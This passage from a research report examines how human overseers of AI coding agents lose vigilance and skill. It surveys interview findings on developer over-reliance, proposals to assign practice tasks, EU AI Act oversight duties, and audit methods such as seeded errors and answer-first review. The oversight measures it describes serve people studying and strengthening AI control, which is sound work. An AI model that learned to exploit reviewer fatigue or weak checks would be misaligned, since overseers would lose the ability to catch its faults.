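The most direct evidence about agents comes from interviews with software developers by Dhanorkar and colleagues (2026). According to Mitchell and colleagues' account of the findings, experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to match what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also grew distant from the code they had to review, which made even simple faults hard to find and fix. They relied too heavily on the agent when it worked in a programming language new to them.

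These are Ben's and Carla's mistakes more than Anna's. A developer can trust a plan too much on the first day of using an agent, without having lost any skill. Interviews also can't show how many faults the developers missed, or whether they would have caught more a year earlier.

The paper presents no experiment of its own, and its evidence for lasting loss of skill comes mostly from research into other activities. One study it cites found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But the study measured this while they were using the model, so the result may reflect less effort rather than lost skill.

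Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise in the middle of a long plan. This is a good reason to expect agents to be harder to oversee, but it doesn't show that people get worse at overseeing them. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Their reply to this is stronger. They argue that explanations can be wrong, that people seldom read them closely, and that no screen design removes the fatigue of approving actions for hours.

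### Assigning tasks for the sake of practice

Tomašev and colleagues propose a system in which software splits a job into tasks and assigns each to a suitable person or agent. They share Bainbridge's worry about leaving people only the exceptions to handle, and add that in the worst case people would be there mainly to take the blame.

The system would occasionally assign people tasks for practice, treating learning as an aim alongside cost and speed. It would track each junior employee's progress, and the agent would supply templates at first. The authors prefer this to having juniors watch an agent work. Experienced staff might also have to explain their judgements in writing or list in advance how the work could fail. The system would rarely interrupt people on low-stakes tasks, because overseers who get too many requests start approving them automatically.

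These untested proposals would be harder to carry out in software development than in medical coding. A registry can pick archived reports that depend on a particular rule, because experts have already coded them. A software team has to guess how hard a task is before anyone has done it, and a bad guess may waste a day instead of eight minutes. Archived tasks would help software teams too, if they kept the original code and knew how the change had turned out.

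### What EU law requires of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act has two articles on people who oversee *high-risk* systems, a legal category for AI that could seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the company that supplies such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The system must also help them stay aware of automation bias, a term the article uses. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border control.

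Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which could provide data on how reviewers work.

Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work. A court might decide that the duty is continuous, so that Anna stopped being a suitable overseer when she forgot the rule. But the two articles set no test or minimum amount of practice that would reveal that she was no longer suitable. American reactor operators, by contrast, have to work a fixed number of shifts every quarter.

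Awareness of automation bias is also weak protection, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions did not prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, concludes that the law, by focusing on suppliers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For a registry, the context would include how many reports a reviewer must clear each day.

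These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Systems already in use by then will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

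The same amendment weakened a broader duty on organisations, which previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough and now only have to take measures to support that understanding. But it requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, which would be an obvious place to say how overseers should stay competent.

### Would coding software count as high-risk?

A medical coding system probably isn't high-risk under the EU AI Act if it only assigns codes for statistics or billing. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because Annex III lists its use. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026) explains that whether software is a medical device depends almost entirely on what its maker says it is for. A summary of the same EU guidance, *MDCG 2019-11 Applicability (SaMD Qualification)*, lists billing software as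 an example of software that is not a device. The same coding model could be high-risk if a company sold it to help doctors choose treatments.

The entries in Annex III of the EU AI Act closest to medical coding concern life and health insurance risks and the triage of emergency patients, according to a summary by Bauer Group, a company that checked the list against its own business. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to make it easier to decide whether a system is high-risk. But they are not binding, and Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

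Software that manages the reviewers is more likely to be high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* explains that Annex III covers AI that assigns tasks according to individual behaviour or characteristics, or that monitors and evaluates workers. A deferral rule that learned each reviewer's error record and assigned reports accordingly might therefore qualify even if the automated coder did not. The skill-based assignments that Tomašev and colleagues propose might also qualify. Giving every reviewer the same 25 practice reports a quarter should avoid the high-risk classification.

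An agent that writes ordinary business software is not obviously on the list either. Many people who oversee agents may therefore have no legal right to the training and support that Article 26 requires.

### Which parts of the coding design transfer?

| Part of the design | Use with agents | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Random unaided work | Yes, as practice | Paid time |
| Seeded errors | Yes | Realistic mistakes that nobody releases by accident |
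| Testing people without the tool | Yes | Tasks with an agreed result |
| Answering before seeing the suggestion | In a shorter form | A few minutes before each review |
| Threshold with a guaranteed error rate | Only for checkable tasks | Many past tasks marked right or wrong |
| Deferral to whoever is likelier to be right | Only for checkable tasks | The same, plus people's own answers |
| Comparing two independent answers | Only for checkable tasks | One correct answer |

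Doing randomly selected tasks unaided gives programmers practice, as it does registrars, but measuring errors this way takes much more time in programming. Recoding 670 reports takes about 84 hours. Redoing 670 software tasks at eight hours each would take 5,360 hours, or more than two and a half years of one person's work. An audit needs fewer tasks when failures are frequent, but telling a 20% failure rate from a 30% one still takes about 137 tasks, or some 1,100 hours. Somebody also has to judge each result, because two programmers will write different code even when both versions work.

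Seeded errors are more useful for AI agents than for medical coding. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in an agent's output and giving reviewers who miss them a break, different work or retraining. Jarmak shows that a purely random sample can contain too few defects to measure reviewers' detection rate reliably. If 20 pieces of work in 1,000 are defective, a sample of 100 will contain about two defects, and missing one of them changes the measured rate by 50 percentage points.

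False alarms are harder to count. Two experts can agree that a report should be coded 8046, but they can rarely be sure that a long program has no undiscovered faults, so an apparent false alarm may point to a real fault. Program changes that have run for years without trouble are a reasonable substitute for work known to be correct.

If an overseer could never do the task, a low score on a test without the tool shows that they are the wrong overseer or need training, not that the agent has eroded their skill. Teams should run the test before they introduce an agent, for the same reason that registries should.

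Asking reviewers to answer before they see the AI's suggestion is impractical if the answer is a whole program. They could instead write down which files a change should affect and what might go wrong, then compare their notes with what the agent did. That keeps some of the benefit of answering first, though nobody seems to have tested it on software.

Some warning signs can be tracked without knowing the correct answers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, whether people overrule the agent less often, and whether they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. All of these signs are ambiguous, since people should overrule an agent less often if it has improved. They also warn that such tracking is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure loses its value once people know they are judged by it. A team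 could use these signs to decide when to plant more errors, rather than to grade anyone.

For open-ended work, Tomašev and colleagues recommend dividing a job until someone can verify the result of each piece. People could check a research agent's calculations, citations and code even if they could not check its conclusion, and they could practise and take tests on those pieces. The tests would not show whether anyone could still tell that the agent had chosen the wrong question or left out an important experiment.
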